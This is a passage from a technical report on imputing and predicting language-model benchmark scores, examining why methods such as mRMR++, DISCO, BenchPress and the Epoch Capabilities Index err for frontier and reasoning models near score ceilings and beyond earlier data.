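The strength split might have inflated the errors by leaving out the middle 20% of models and by using only 50% of the models as sources instead of 75%. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, ran a version that controls for both. They always used 30 source models, drawn from the whole range, the weakest 70% or the weakest 50%. In the last two cases the targets were the strongest 30%, so drawing from the weakest 70% left no gap in the ranking between the source pool and the targets.

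Their own method, mRMR++, selects questions that are informative about the full score but overlap little with one another. It then fits a regression that also accounts for pairs of answers. The table shows average errors in points on seven Open LLM Leaderboard benchmarks when the target answers 10% of the questions.

| Method | Sources from whole range | Sources from weakest 70% | Sources from weakest 50% |
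|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR++ | 1.5 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| GP-IRT | 1.9 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Plain average | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| AIPW | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The error of mRMR++ rose by nine points between the first column and the last, and closing the gap removed only three of those points. Even then, the error was five times as large as with the same number of source models drawn from the whole range.

The rankings from mRMR++ also got worse. With sources from the whole range, it put about 8% of pairs of target models in the wrong order. This rose to 21% without the gap and 24% with it, while the plain average's error rate stayed between 11% and 13%.

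Bowyer and colleagues also held out whole model families, such as all the Qwen or Llama models, while keeping the full range of strength among the source models. The error of mRMR++ stayed at 1.5 points, so a model from an unfamiliar developer was no harder to predict than any other. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found the same when they removed a target's own company from their table.

This second test applies new methods to the leaderboard results that Zhang, Dorner and Hardt had processed, and adds no new data. The leaderboard contains openly released models, so neither test shows how the methods would do on the strongest proprietary ones.

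### Later methods

Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, developed a more sophisticated version of the AIPW idea. A factor model fitted to older models' results predicts the new model's result on each question, and the method uses these predictions to choose which question to ask next. Each real answer corrects the estimate, with more weight on questions that had a low chance of selection. In their experiments, ordinary random sampling needed up to five times as many questions to produce confidence intervals as narrow.

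Wu and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased even if the factor model is wrong. The proof treats the new model's answers as fixed and relies only on the random choice of questions, so it applies equally to frontier models. But the fivefold saving depends on good predictions from the factor model, so it may not hold for a model unlike its predecessors.

Other methods avoid only part of the problem. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (2026) proves that its method needs fewer questions than a plain average, but it assumes that the new model's responses can be usefully compared with those of models already scored. *Scales++* (2025) chooses questions by the mental skills they require instead of by which models failed them. Older models therefore don't affect which questions are chosen, but Zhang, Dorner and Hardt found that this choice matters much less than how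 the method turns the answers into a score.

A more promising approach is to examine how a model reached its answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tried to predict a target model's ability on harder questions using only easy ones it had answered correctly. A language model compared the target's written solutions with those of models from the previous half-year. For 16 models released in late 2025 and early 2026, this cut the squared error by a factor of 5.3 compared with assigning every target the average ability of the older models. That baseline is easy to beat when newer models are generally stronger. In mathematics and science, where the researchers could also test earlier periods, the comparisons failed to beat it in four of ten cases.

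### Is the strength split too harsh?

Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues (*DISCO*, 2025) call splitting models by strength an artificial stress test. They prefer to split by release date, because users predict new models' performance from old models, and many new models are no stronger than the best old ones. Their method picks the questions on which source models disagree most, then feeds the target's answer probabilities on those questions into a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

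DISCO was trained on leaderboard models published before 13 January 2024 and tested on later ones. With 100 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, its average error was 1.07 points, compared with 3.45 for the plain average. Its ranking of the newer models correlated at 0.987 with the true ranking, almost the same as the 0.986 in a random split.

This near-identical result suggests that the date split required little extrapolation. Many of the leaderboard's newest models are of modest strength, so a method can predict their scores by interpolating between older models. A frontier release, by contrast, is by definition at or near the top.

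Rubinstein and colleagues also tested splits by strength, but reported only how well DISCO ranked the targets. When the weakest 90% of models predicted the strongest 10%, the gap between the groups was 0.07 points, and DISCO's rank correlation was 0.98, compared with 0.90 for the plain average. When the weakest 50% predicted the strongest 30%, the gap was 8.18 points and the correlations were 0.89 and 0.87, a difference well within the noise. The researchers accept that this is a failure, but consider such a large gap unrealistic. They add that occasional full evaluations of new models would keep the gap small.

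Predicted scores can have large errors even when they rank the models well. A random forest predicts by averaging scores from its training data, so its prediction cannot exceed the best source model's score. If the researchers sorted the models by the benchmark they were predicting, every estimate in the test with an 8.18-point gap was at least 8.18 points too low, even though the order was mostly right. In the test with almost no gap, each target's predicted score was still too low by at least the target's lead over the best source model.

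Splitting by date doesn't always remove the problem either. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) used older models to predict newer ones across whole benchmarks, which is closer to score imputation. On HELM Lite, the new models were harder to predict than randomly chosen ones, however the researchers selected the known benchmarks. The difference appeared only after they adjusted for how new models differ from old ones as a group. Without that adjustment, a method can score well by predicting that new models will generally score higher, even if it can't tell them apart. With it, their main method explained 31 percentage points less of the variation for new models than for random ones.

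The 50/30 split probably overstates the error for an ordinary frontier release. The previous leaders are already in the data, and the new model often beats them by only a few points on a given benchmark. In the release-date test of BenchPress, the corrected error with five seed scores was typically about 6 points. That test uses a different method on a different task, but it also suggests that double-digit errors are not the norm.

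However, mRMR++ still had an average error of 7.6 points with the gap removed, so leaving out the middle models doesn't fully explain the problem. The size of the new model's lead matters more. In one ImageNet experiment, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt used only source models that scored below 80%. The regression still beat the plain average for targets similar to those models, but became much less accurate for targets above 80%. A release that slightly beats the old record should therefore be far easier to predict than one that beats it by a wide margin.

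## Why do predictions go wrong above the range of earlier scores?

Predictions go wrong above the range of earlier scores mostly because those scores do not show what happens there. To predict how a model stronger than its predecessors will score, a method has to extend a curve, and scores near 0% or 100% determine that curve poorly. Distance from the data adds less error than one might expect. The methods add more, because they pull unusual models towards an ordinary profile and compare each model with whichever others took the same test.

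### Near-zero scores barely determine a curve

Suppose only two source models have taken a hard benchmark. One has an ability of 0 on a common scale and scored 1%, and the other has an ability of 1 and scored 2%. Their logits are −4.60 and −3.89, a rise of 0.70 per unit of ability. At that rate, a target model with an ability of 4 should have a logit of about −1.8, which is a score of 14%.

If the second model had scored 4% instead, the slope would double and the prediction would be 75%. On a benchmark of 100 questions, the difference between 2% and 4% is two right answers. A model that averages 2% on such questions will get four or more out of 100 right about one time in seven, so luck alone could produce either prediction.

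The same two questions change the prediction far less in the middle of the range. If the source models had scored 30% and 40%, the prediction would be 72%. Raising the second score to 42% would make it 78%, a change of 6 points instead of 60.

A score of exactly zero is worse still. It has no finite logit, so the method has to replace it with some small number to keep the arithmetic finite, and the choice of that number can decide the prediction. If the weaker model scored 0% and the stronger one 2%, replacing the zero with 0.5% gives a prediction of 58%, while replacing it with 0.1% gives 99%.

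BenchPress's standardisation has a similar effect to drawing a line through two points. The column's standard deviation in logits acts as the slope, and when every source model scores near zero, much of that standard deviation is due to luck. BenchPress requires at least eight models per benchmark, which averages out some of the luck, but scores near zero can't be used to tell how steeply later scores will rise. On some tasks, scores have risen abruptly.

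The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) prevents large swings like the one from 14% to 75%. According to Epoch AI, its current version uses all the benchmarks together to estimate how much slopes usually vary, which pulls a poorly determined slope towards a typical value. But the prediction for the hard benchmark then depends largely on how scores rose on other benchmarks. The index also leaves out any model without at least four scores between 10% and 90%. This makes the models' capability estimates more reliable, but it doesn't ensure that each benchmark has scores on the steep part of its curve.

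### Near the ceiling, one question can decide the estimate

AIME, a mathematics contest whose scores many developers report, has 30 questions. Going from 15 right answers to 16 raises the logit by 0.13, and going from 28 to 29 raises it by 0.73. A perfect score has no finite logit, so the size of the last step, from 29 to 30, depends on how the method handles 100%.

This matters when a nearly perfect score is a seed score for predicting something harder. Suppose a new model's only known result is on a 30-question contest, where earlier models have an average logit of 2.2 (a score of 90%). The benchmark to be predicted is much harder, with an average logit of −1.4 (20%). Both have a standard deviation of 1. With a single seed score, BenchPress gives the model the same standing on every benchmark, which leads to these estimates:

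| Contest result | Logit | Predicted score on the hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 28 of 30 | 2.64 | 28% |
| 29 of 30 | 3.37 | 44% |
| 30 of 30, treated as 99% | 4.60 | 73% |
| 30 of 30, treated as 99.9% | 6.91 | 96% |

Scoring 30 rather than 29 on a 30-question test is very weak evidence that a model is stronger. A model that answers 97% of such questions correctly in the long run will get all 30 right about 40% of the time.

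Other seed scores reduce the problem but don't remove it. With five seed scores, the choice between 99% and 99.9% shifts the model's average standing by 0.46 standard deviations, which would raise an estimate on the hard benchmark from 50% to 61%.

Perfect scores occur in the data. For GPT-5.2 on AIME 2025, Zeng and Papailiopoulos record 100% from OpenAI's release announcement and 99% from a model card. BenchPress uses the 100% because its rules rank announcements above model cards.

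The ECI has a similar weakness. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) announced a version that gives each capability a range of plausible values. This version models scores with a beta distribution, which excludes exactly 0 and 1, so Epoch AI clips every score to between 0.1% and 99.9% before fitting. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, November 2026) reported that the choice of clipping value affects the index.

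The formula for the beta distribution shows why. For a score *s*, written as a fraction, the likelihood contains the factor

$$(1-s)^{\,b-1}, \qquad b = (1-\mu)\,\frac{1-4\sigma_b^2}{4\sigma_b^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the score expected from the model's capability and $\sigma_b$ is the benchmark's noise level. As *s* approaches 1, this factor shrinks towards zero if *b* is above 1 and grows without limit if *b* is below 1. It never settles, so no clipping value is close enough to 100% to make the choice harmless.

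At a noise level of 0.1, the central value Epoch AI assumes before seeing the data, a perfect score clipped to 99% favours an expected score of 97% over one of 90% by about 12 to 1. If the perfect score is clipped to 99.9% instead, the ratio is about 600 to 1. A model's other scores limit how far this can move its index value, but they constrain it less when the model has several perfect scores and few others.

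Strong models get nearly the same score on a saturated benchmark, even when none of them scores perfectly. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 set an index record of 174. On Epoch AI's curve for ARC-AGI, a model at 174 should score 99.8% and one at 180 should score 99.9%. The BenchPress table lists 400 tasks for the first version of ARC-AGI, so the difference would be less than one task. On the flatter curve for WeirdML, the same two models should score 91% and 94%.

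Flatter curves have a drawback too. As *a benchmark is a sensor* explains, a test whose questions are all about equally hard is very sensitive within a narrow range of ability. Spreading the same number of questions over many levels of difficulty widens the range the test can measure but makes the results noisier at each level.

Most capable models score within a few points of one another on a saturated benchmark, so these scores are easy to predict but are a poor basis for judging how strong a new model is. Epoch AI calculates a model's index for a single domain, such as mathematics, only if the model has at least two scores between 5% and 95% in that domain. BenchPress has no such rule for its seed scores.

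### Distance alone widens the error only moderately

Even if the curve has the right shape, its position and slope are uncertain, and an error in the slope matters more the further the curve is extended. For a straight line fitted by ordinary regression, the variance of the prediction error is

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_0-\bar{x})^2}{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2}\right)$$

In this formula, *n* is the number of source models, $x$ is a source model's ability, $\bar{x}$ is the average of these abilities, $x_0$ is the target model's ability, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of scores around the line. Inside the brackets, the 1 accounts for the target's own scatter, 1/*n* for uncertainty about the height of the line, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope.

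For a target *k* standard deviations from the average source model, the formula simplifies to $\sigma^2(1 + (1+k^2)/n)$. The table shows its square root, the standard error.

| Source models on the benchmark | Target 1 standard deviation out | Target 3 standard deviations out | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.12σ | 1.50σ | 34% |
| 30 | 1.03σ | 1.15σ | 12% |

Suppose σ is 0.5 logits, the benchmark has only eight source models, and the predicted score is 50%. One standard error either side of that prediction covers 36% to 64% for the nearer target and 32% to 68% for the more distant one. Both ranges are wide, but distance accounts for little of their width.

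In Zhang, Dorner and Hardt's experiment, the regression's average error more than quadrupled when all the targets were stronger than the sources. The formula gives a much smaller increase for a single measure of ability. Each further predictor adds a distance term, so the increase is larger for methods that use many predictors. With two unrelated factors, eight source models and a target 3 standard deviations from the mean on both factors, the standard error is 1.84σ. The error of a regression on 50 separate questions can grow considerably more this way. However, the formula still assumes that the relationship learned from weak models holds for strong ones.

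If that assumption fails, the errors can be much larger than the formula implies. The curve may have the wrong shape, for example. Besides the logit, Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested the probit, a transform based on the normal distribution that also turns an S-curve into a straight line. With otherwise identical settings, the median errors were 4.63 points for the logit and 4.62 for the probit, so the existing scores are no basis for preferring either.

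The logit and probit can still give very different predictions outside the range of the data. In the example with source models at 1% and 4%, the logit predicts 75% for the strong target and the probit predicts 49%. The regression's standard error is calculated as if the chosen transform were correct, so it doesn't include this 26-point difference.

The factors can also be wrong. Suppose a new model has an ability on which the source models did not differ at all. The sum $\sum(x-\bar{x})^2$ for that ability is zero, so a method that included it as a factor would have infinite variance. In practice, a method fitted to the source models has no factor for the new ability, so its calculated uncertainty stays misleadingly small.

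### Shrinkage pulls unusual models towards a flat profile

The penalty that BenchPress puts on large corrections also holds back a model that really is unusual. If the benchmarks' numbers are fixed and there is one factor, the target's number on that factor is

$$u = \frac{\sum v_b\, r_b}{\sum v_b^2 + 0.1}$$

The sums run over the seed benchmarks. Here $v_b$ is the benchmark's number on the factor, and $r_b$ is the target's standardised score minus the model offset. Without the penalty of 0.1 in the denominator, this would be an ordinary least-squares fit. With only a few seed scores, $\sum v_b^2$ is small, so the penalty has a large effect.

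For example, suppose a model is 2 standard deviations above average in mathematics and exactly average in coding. If its seed scores are split evenly between the two, its offset is 1, so the correction should add 1 in mathematics and subtract 1 in coding. Suppose also that the factor separating the two has a value of 0.2 for mathematics and −0.2 for coding. The correction is then only 0.44 with one seed score of each kind, and 0.80 with five of each.

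This model should score 90% on another mathematics benchmark with an average logit of −1 and a standard deviation of 1.6. BenchPress would predict 79% with two seed scores and 87% with ten. With no correction, it would predict 65%.

The penalty applies only to the correction, so BenchPress pulls its predictions for strong models towards being equally good at everything, rather than towards average overall strength. Probabilistic matrix factorisation, one of the alternatives Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested, also shrinks the factors that represent overall strength.

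Shrinkage reduces error on average when the target model is typical of the group the method learned from, because an extreme result is then likely to be partly luck. But if the model comes from a stronger or differently trained generation, an extreme result is much more likely to be real. The amount of shrinkage that works best on randomly hidden scores can therefore be too much for a frontier release.

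Random hiding also gives little guidance on how large the penalty should be. A penalty ten times smaller gave a median error of 4.62 points, almost the same as the 4.63 from the chosen setting. But for the model in the example, the smaller penalty would raise the estimate based on two seed scores from 79% to 88%, if the benchmarks' numbers stayed the same.

### A benchmark's average depends on which models took it

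Because BenchPress standardises each column separately, an average result counts as zero whether every model took the benchmark or only the strong ones did.

If abilities follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the strongest third of models have an average ability of about 1.1. Suppose a new model with an ability of 1.1 takes only benchmarks that only this top third took. Its results there are average, so its offset is zero. On a benchmark that every model took, with an average logit of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, the new model should score 29%, but before any correction BenchPress would predict the overall average of 12%.

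For a much stronger model, the error goes the other way, and a selective comparison group can make the model look too strong instead of too weak. A model with an ability of 3 is 3.6 standard deviations above the average of the top third, because the models in that group are close together in ability. BenchPress would also place it 3.6 standard deviations above average on the common benchmark, and predict 83% instead of 73%.

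The correction can fix some of this because many models have scores on both kinds of benchmark. In the completed table, ranking models by the main factor gives an order similar to ranking them by their simple average standing, with a rank correlation of 0.893. We would expect the remaining disagreement if the correction adjusts for different comparison groups, but it could have other causes.

The ECI largely avoids the problem by estimating every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together. The difficulty estimate therefore accounts for the strength of the models tested, even if only strong models were tested on a benchmark. This requires enough models with scores on both new and old benchmarks to link the two. Epoch AI acknowledges that adding models and benchmarks can slightly shift the index values even of models with no new scores.

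### Guarantees for filling tables do not cover a new release

Mathematicians have proved that it is possible to recover a low-rank table from a small share of its cells, under conditions that a newly released model doesn't meet. Candès and Recht (2008), in *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, showed that for most *n* × *n* tables of rank *r*, an efficient algorithm recovers every missing cell exactly, with very high probability, if the number of known cells is at least

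$$C\,n^{1.2}\,r \log n$$

where *C* is a constant. The result assumes that the scores contain no noise, that the rank is small, and that the known cells were chosen uniformly at random.

The proof doesn't give a value for *C*. If *C* were 1, a table with 133 rows and columns and two factors would need about 3,460 known cells, but the May 2026 table has 2,604. Completion could still work, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, but the theorem offers little reassurance for a table this small.

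The theorem also requires incoherence, meaning that each factor is spread over many rows and columns. Candès and Recht measure this with coherence, which for the rows of a table with *n* rows and *r* factors is 1 when the factors are spread as evenly as possible and reaches *n*/*r* when a factor can belong to a single row. For a table with 84 models as rows and two factors, the maximum is 42. In their example, a table is zero everywhere except in one row, and no method can recover it without seeing nearly all of that row. A model with an ability that no other model shares poses a similar problem. Its other scores can show that it is strong, but not how strong it is on untested benchmarks that need the new ability.

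*Fast Exact Matrix Completion with Finite Samples (2014)* makes the same two assumptions, incoherence and uniform sampling, and treats each cell as known with the same probability *p*, so every row should have roughly the same share of known cells. *The Power of Convex Relaxation (2009)* gives the probability that a particular row of *n* cells is empty as $(1-p)^n$. With 133 benchmarks and 23.3% of cells filled, this probability is less than one in a thousand trillion.

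Under this kind of sampling, a given model's row would also have five or fewer known scores only about once in two billion tries. Theorems that hold "with high probability" don't have to cover such rows, but newly released models often have this few scores.

The filled cells are not a random sample either. *Missing Not at Random in Matrix Completion (2019)* warns that methods which assume uniform sampling can make overly optimistic predictions when the known values are a biased selection. If developers tend to publish good results, the predictions for the empty cells will be too high. One remedy is to estimate how likely each cell was to be filled and give more weight to the unlikely ones. A score with a 5% chance of publication would count 20 times as much as one that was certain to appear.

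This remedy fails when the probability is zero. *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift (2023)* points out that guarantees for such methods usually depend on the lowest probability that any cell is known, so they guarantee nothing when a whole block of cells is always missing. Score tables contain such blocks wherever nobody has run old models on new benchmarks. *Matrix completion with data-dependent missingness probabilities (2021)* handles the case where the chance of seeing a value depends only on the value itself, but a developer's decision to publish a score may also depend on the model's other results or on a competitor's.

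Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Nearest Neighbors*, drop the assumptions that every cell had some chance of being observed and that cells go missing independently. They also bound the error for individual cells, whereas most earlier results bound only an average over the whole table, which can hide a badly predicted model. In a table of 84 models with the same number of scores each, if one model's scores were all wrong by 20 points and the rest were exact, the root-mean-square error would be only 2.2 points.

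The method finds source models that have scores on both the benchmark to be predicted and a set of benchmarks for which the target model's scores are known. It weights the source models' scores to reproduce the target's known scores, then uses the same weights to estimate the missing score. In simulations where a value's chance of being observed depended on the value itself, the method was more accurate than two standard methods adjusted for biased selection.

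The method can extrapolate because the weights don't have to lie between 0 and 1. In the worked example with models P, Q and R, the stronger model scores 95% on benchmark A and 88% on B, which correspond to logits of 3 and 2. These equal twice R's logits minus Q's. The same combination on benchmark C gives a logit of 3, or 95%, which matches the earlier estimate. But if each source score has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the resulting error in the prediction has a standard deviation of 2.24σ, compared with 0.71σ for a target halfway between Q and R.

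The guarantee still requires the target's factors to be a linear combination of the source models' factors. A stronger version of familiar models can meet this requirement, as the example shows, but a model with a new factor can't. The theory also assumes that the pattern of missing scores is unrelated to the noise in them. This assumption fails if a developer withholds a result because it was unexpectedly bad.

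Agarwal and colleagues note that the factors are hidden, so nobody can check the first condition directly. They suggest checking how well the weighted source models reproduce the target's known scores. This test is weak for a new release because five source models with sufficiently different results can reproduce any five seed scores exactly, whether or not the new model has an ability that they lack.

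## What changes when a new kind of model appears, such as reasoning models?

Imputed scores can be wrong for a new kind of model even if it is no stronger overall than the models already in the table, because a new training method can raise some scores much more than others. In BenchPress's release test, for example, early reasoning models were harder to predict than ordinary models released in the same months. With five seed scores, most of this extra error was gone for models released later in 2025, when the table had more reasoning models to learn from. Differences between developers' models have lasted longer.

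### Why thinking at length raises scores unevenly

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. They learn to do this through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The model can then use more computation on a hard question, for example by trying an approach, checking the result and starting again.

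More thinking helps most when the model can work out the answer from the question, as in a mathematics or programming contest. It helps less with factual recall, because it usually can't supply a fact the model didn't learn in training. The training method adds to the imbalance. As Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points out, software can check answers in mathematics and programming automatically, which makes these fields natural targets for reinforcement learning.

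DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly, in December 2024. Twenty-five days later it released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained from the same base model. Epoch AI puts V3 at 133.1 and R1 at 139.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best non-reasoning models were gaining about 6 points a year, so the difference between V3 and R1 equals about a year of progress.

The same gain on the index produces different percentage-point gains on different benchmarks. A gain of 6.6 index points would lift a model from 50% to 63% on WeirdML, but from 50% to 80% on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper curve. An imputation method that has learned both slopes can account for this difference. Its estimates go wrong when mathematics scores rise by more than the model's overall gain implies and recall scores rise by less.

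A model can score much higher on a knowledge test mostly by guessing less, with little improvement in recall. In a more recent comparison, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored much higher than its predecessor on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers. Most of the gain came from a fall in the hallucination rate, from 92% to 51%, while accuracy rose only modestly. Both are reasoning models, so the arrival of reasoning does not explain the change.

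### Old relationships mislead even for a model of ordinary strength

Suppose every source model has the same standing in mathematics as in factual recall. A developer takes an average model and trains it to reason, which raises its standing by 1.5 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.2 in recall. Its average standing is now 0.85, well within the range of the source models.

Suppose also that the average score is 50% on the mathematics benchmark and 30% on the recall benchmark, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.8 logits. The new model should then score 90% in mathematics and 33% in recall. If its only seed score comes from another mathematics benchmark, BenchPress predicts 59% for recall. If the seed score comes from another recall benchmark, it predicts 57% for mathematics.

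Using seed scores of both kinds reduces the worst errors but doesn't remove them. The model offset becomes 0.85, which gives 78% in mathematics and 46% in recall. The correction can't separate mathematics from recall, because the source models provide no factor that distinguishes them.

Once the table contains a few reasoning models, the method can learn a factor that distinguishes them from other models, because their mathematics scores are high relative to their recall scores. It can then use a new model's seed scores in mathematics and recall to place the model on that factor.

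### Researchers have measured a break in the trend

In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI tested whether AI progress had sped up. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted later results, mainly over the following six months. Three of the measures had accelerated: the ECI, a separate index of mathematics benchmarks, and METR's time horizon (the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time).

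For these three, two separate straight lines fitted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

The fourth measure, an index built from WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. This benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in recent training. However, the WeirdML data covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the analysis could have missed a modest break in the trend.

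If progress in mathematics sped up and progress on WeirdML didn't, the relationship between them changed. Suppose both had been rising by 10 index points a year, and mathematics then rose by 25 while WeirdML still rose by 10. A method fitted to the older models would predict a 25-point rise on WeirdML too. That is 15 points too many, so the method would predict a score of 77% for a model whose true WeirdML score is 50%.

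The timing of the break is less clear than the two-line fit suggests. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The same analysis dated a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024. The April 2026 report also notes that developers were making several related changes at about the same time, including using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer.

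Imputing scores with a yes-or-no label for reasoning models would therefore capture only part of the change. The label is also imprecise. In its later trend analysis, Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model "for simplicity", including GPT-4.1, which answers without a long chain of reasoning.

### Early reasoning models had larger errors in the release test

DeepSeek-R1 was the earliest target in the release test, and BenchPress had few similar models to learn from. Epoch AI's data include only three earlier reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview, o1-mini and o1.

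Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that with one seed score, the errors were 12.0 points for DeepSeek-R1, 9.2 for o3-mini and 12.4 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With five seed scores, the errors fell to 7.2, 5.9 and 7.5. After the same exponential correction for seed scores as before, the five-seed errors on the hidden scores alone were roughly 9, 8 and 11 points.

The table below groups the 27 targets, leaving out Kimi K2, the only non-reasoning model in the later period. Models that can answer with or without extended thinking, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 Beta, count as reasoning models. Each figure is the median of the published errors, in points.

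| Group | Number of targets | Error, 1 seed score | Error, 5 seed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, January–April 2025 | 5 | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| Reasoning, January–April 2025 | 8 | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Reasoning, later in 2025 | 13 | 9.3 | 4.7 |

With five seed scores, the imputation error was larger for every early reasoning model than for any non-reasoning model from the same months. Both groups had about the same number of scores per target (a median of 34 for reasoning models and 35 for the others), so that number does not explain the gap.

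Reasoning models were also generally stronger, which could explain part of the gap. But GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model, was nearly as strong as DeepSeek-R1 (137.6 on the ECI, compared with 139.7), and its error with one seed score was only half as large, at 6.0 points. BenchPress had more source models for GPT-4.5 (29, compared with 23), but that difference seems too small to explain why DeepSeek-R1's error was twice as large.

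For the later reasoning models, the error with five seed scores was almost as low as for the early non-reasoning models, but the error with one had barely improved. We would expect this if BenchPress had learned the new pattern, because it needs several seed scores before it can use a factor that separates mathematics from recall.

DeepSeek's models show the same contrast. With one seed score, the error for the May 2025 update of R1 was 13.7 points, slightly worse than for the original, but with five it fell to 4.1. But for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the five-seed error was 7.0 points, close to the 7.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though BenchPress had twice as many older models to learn from.

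### Reasoning models are now easier to predict than others

When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores at random, predictions of the hidden scores had smaller errors for reasoning models than for non-reasoning ones (p = 0.003 for the error in points). By May 2026, their table had 84 models, of which 51 were labeled as reasoning models, 31 were labeled as non-reasoning, and two had no label.

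The researchers had expected a model to be easier to predict when the table includes others of its kind. Their result fits this but doesn't prove it, because reasoning models also tend to be newer and to score higher, and higher-scoring models were easier to predict in the same experiment. A direct test would remove most of the reasoning models from the table and check whether the advantage disappeared.

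Their experiment on the age of source models comes close to such a test. The middle third predicted the newest models more accurately than the oldest third did. The researchers attribute the difference to recency, but the middle third also includes many reasoning models, while the oldest third can include only the first few, and this could explain the difference equally well.

Non-reasoning models can also be hard to predict. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 as a model that answers without extended thinking, and a separate thinking version followed in November. BenchPress had 51 older models to learn from, yet its five-seed error for Kimi K2 was 6.1 points. Among the 14 later targets, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a larger error. Non-reasoning models may have become unusual by then, which could explain the error, but a single case can't establish this.

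On this evidence, the extra error from the arrival of reasoning models was mostly temporary. The first ones came out in September 2024, and errors with five seed scores were close to normal for models released from about May 2025, eight months later. Many developers adopted the same approach in that time. A new method used by only one company could take longer to show up in the table.

### One model can have several scores

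Reasoning also makes it less clear which score an imputation method should predict. A model's score depends on how much effort it puts into thinking, which users can often choose, and on the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its working notes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on that benchmark with the standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

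Versions sold under one name can differ as much as models released a year apart. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5 Instant at 143.6 on the ECI, GPT-5.5 at 158.7 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7. The best reasoning models have been gaining about 14 points a year, so the gap between Instant and the standard version equals about 13 months of progress at that rate.

BenchPress's table has one row per model, usually for the setting that the developer emphasises. If it had a row for each setting, the method could infer a model's high-effort scores almost directly from its medium-effort ones, and the tests would overstate the method's accuracy. But using only one row discards information that a user might have. If a developer has published all of a new model's medium-effort scores and only a few high-effort ones, the medium-effort scores would probably be the best available guide to the missing high-effort ones.

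Choosing one setting per model does not fully standardise the data. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that scores in their table may still differ in reasoning effort, because they come from both developers and outside evaluators. If a company reports a model's mathematics score at maximum effort and an outside group tests its coding at medium effort, the model will look more specialised in mathematics than it is, and BenchPress will treat the difference in settings as a difference in ability.

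### Reasoning models from different developers still have different strengths

Reasoning models don't all have the same profile, so adding more of them to the table may not solve the problem. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham looked for patterns in the data behind the ECI. The main component, general capability, accounted for about half the variation. The next was barely distinguishable from noise, but the five models at one end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five at the other were all from OpenAI.

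This "Claudiness" component combined good results on computer-use tasks with weaker results in vision and advanced mathematics. It didn't separate reasoning models from others. The reasoning models GPT-5 and o4-mini were at the same end as three versions of GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. One likely reason is that reasoning models were also stronger overall, so the main component had already captured much of the difference. Burnham also used each model's best score across its reasoning settings, which hides the effect of extra thinking.

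The analysis may understate how much profiles differ. Before looking for components, Burnham filled in the missing scores with a weighted average of the five nearest neighbours' scores. This tends to make an unusual model look more like the others, so any component specific to it is harder to detect.

The second factor in BenchPress's table is broadly similar. Four of the five models at one end are Claude models, and competition mathematics is towards the other end. But Zeng and Papailiopoulos also computed this factor after filling in the table's missing scores, using a method limited to two factors.

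Epoch AI has since measured the pattern more directly by calculating separate indices for software engineering and mathematics. *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models have done better in software engineering than their general index implies across most generations. They have usually done worse in mathematics, but the mathematics indices of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general indices. A method that had learned to lower its mathematics predictions for Claude could therefore now set them too low.

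The newest models differ in the same way. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives these index values:

| Model | General | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | not given | 167 |

We would expect Astra to be two points ahead of Fable 5.1 in software engineering if we used only the general index, but it is three points behind. Both are frontier reasoning models, so labelling each model by its kind would not have corrected the ranking.

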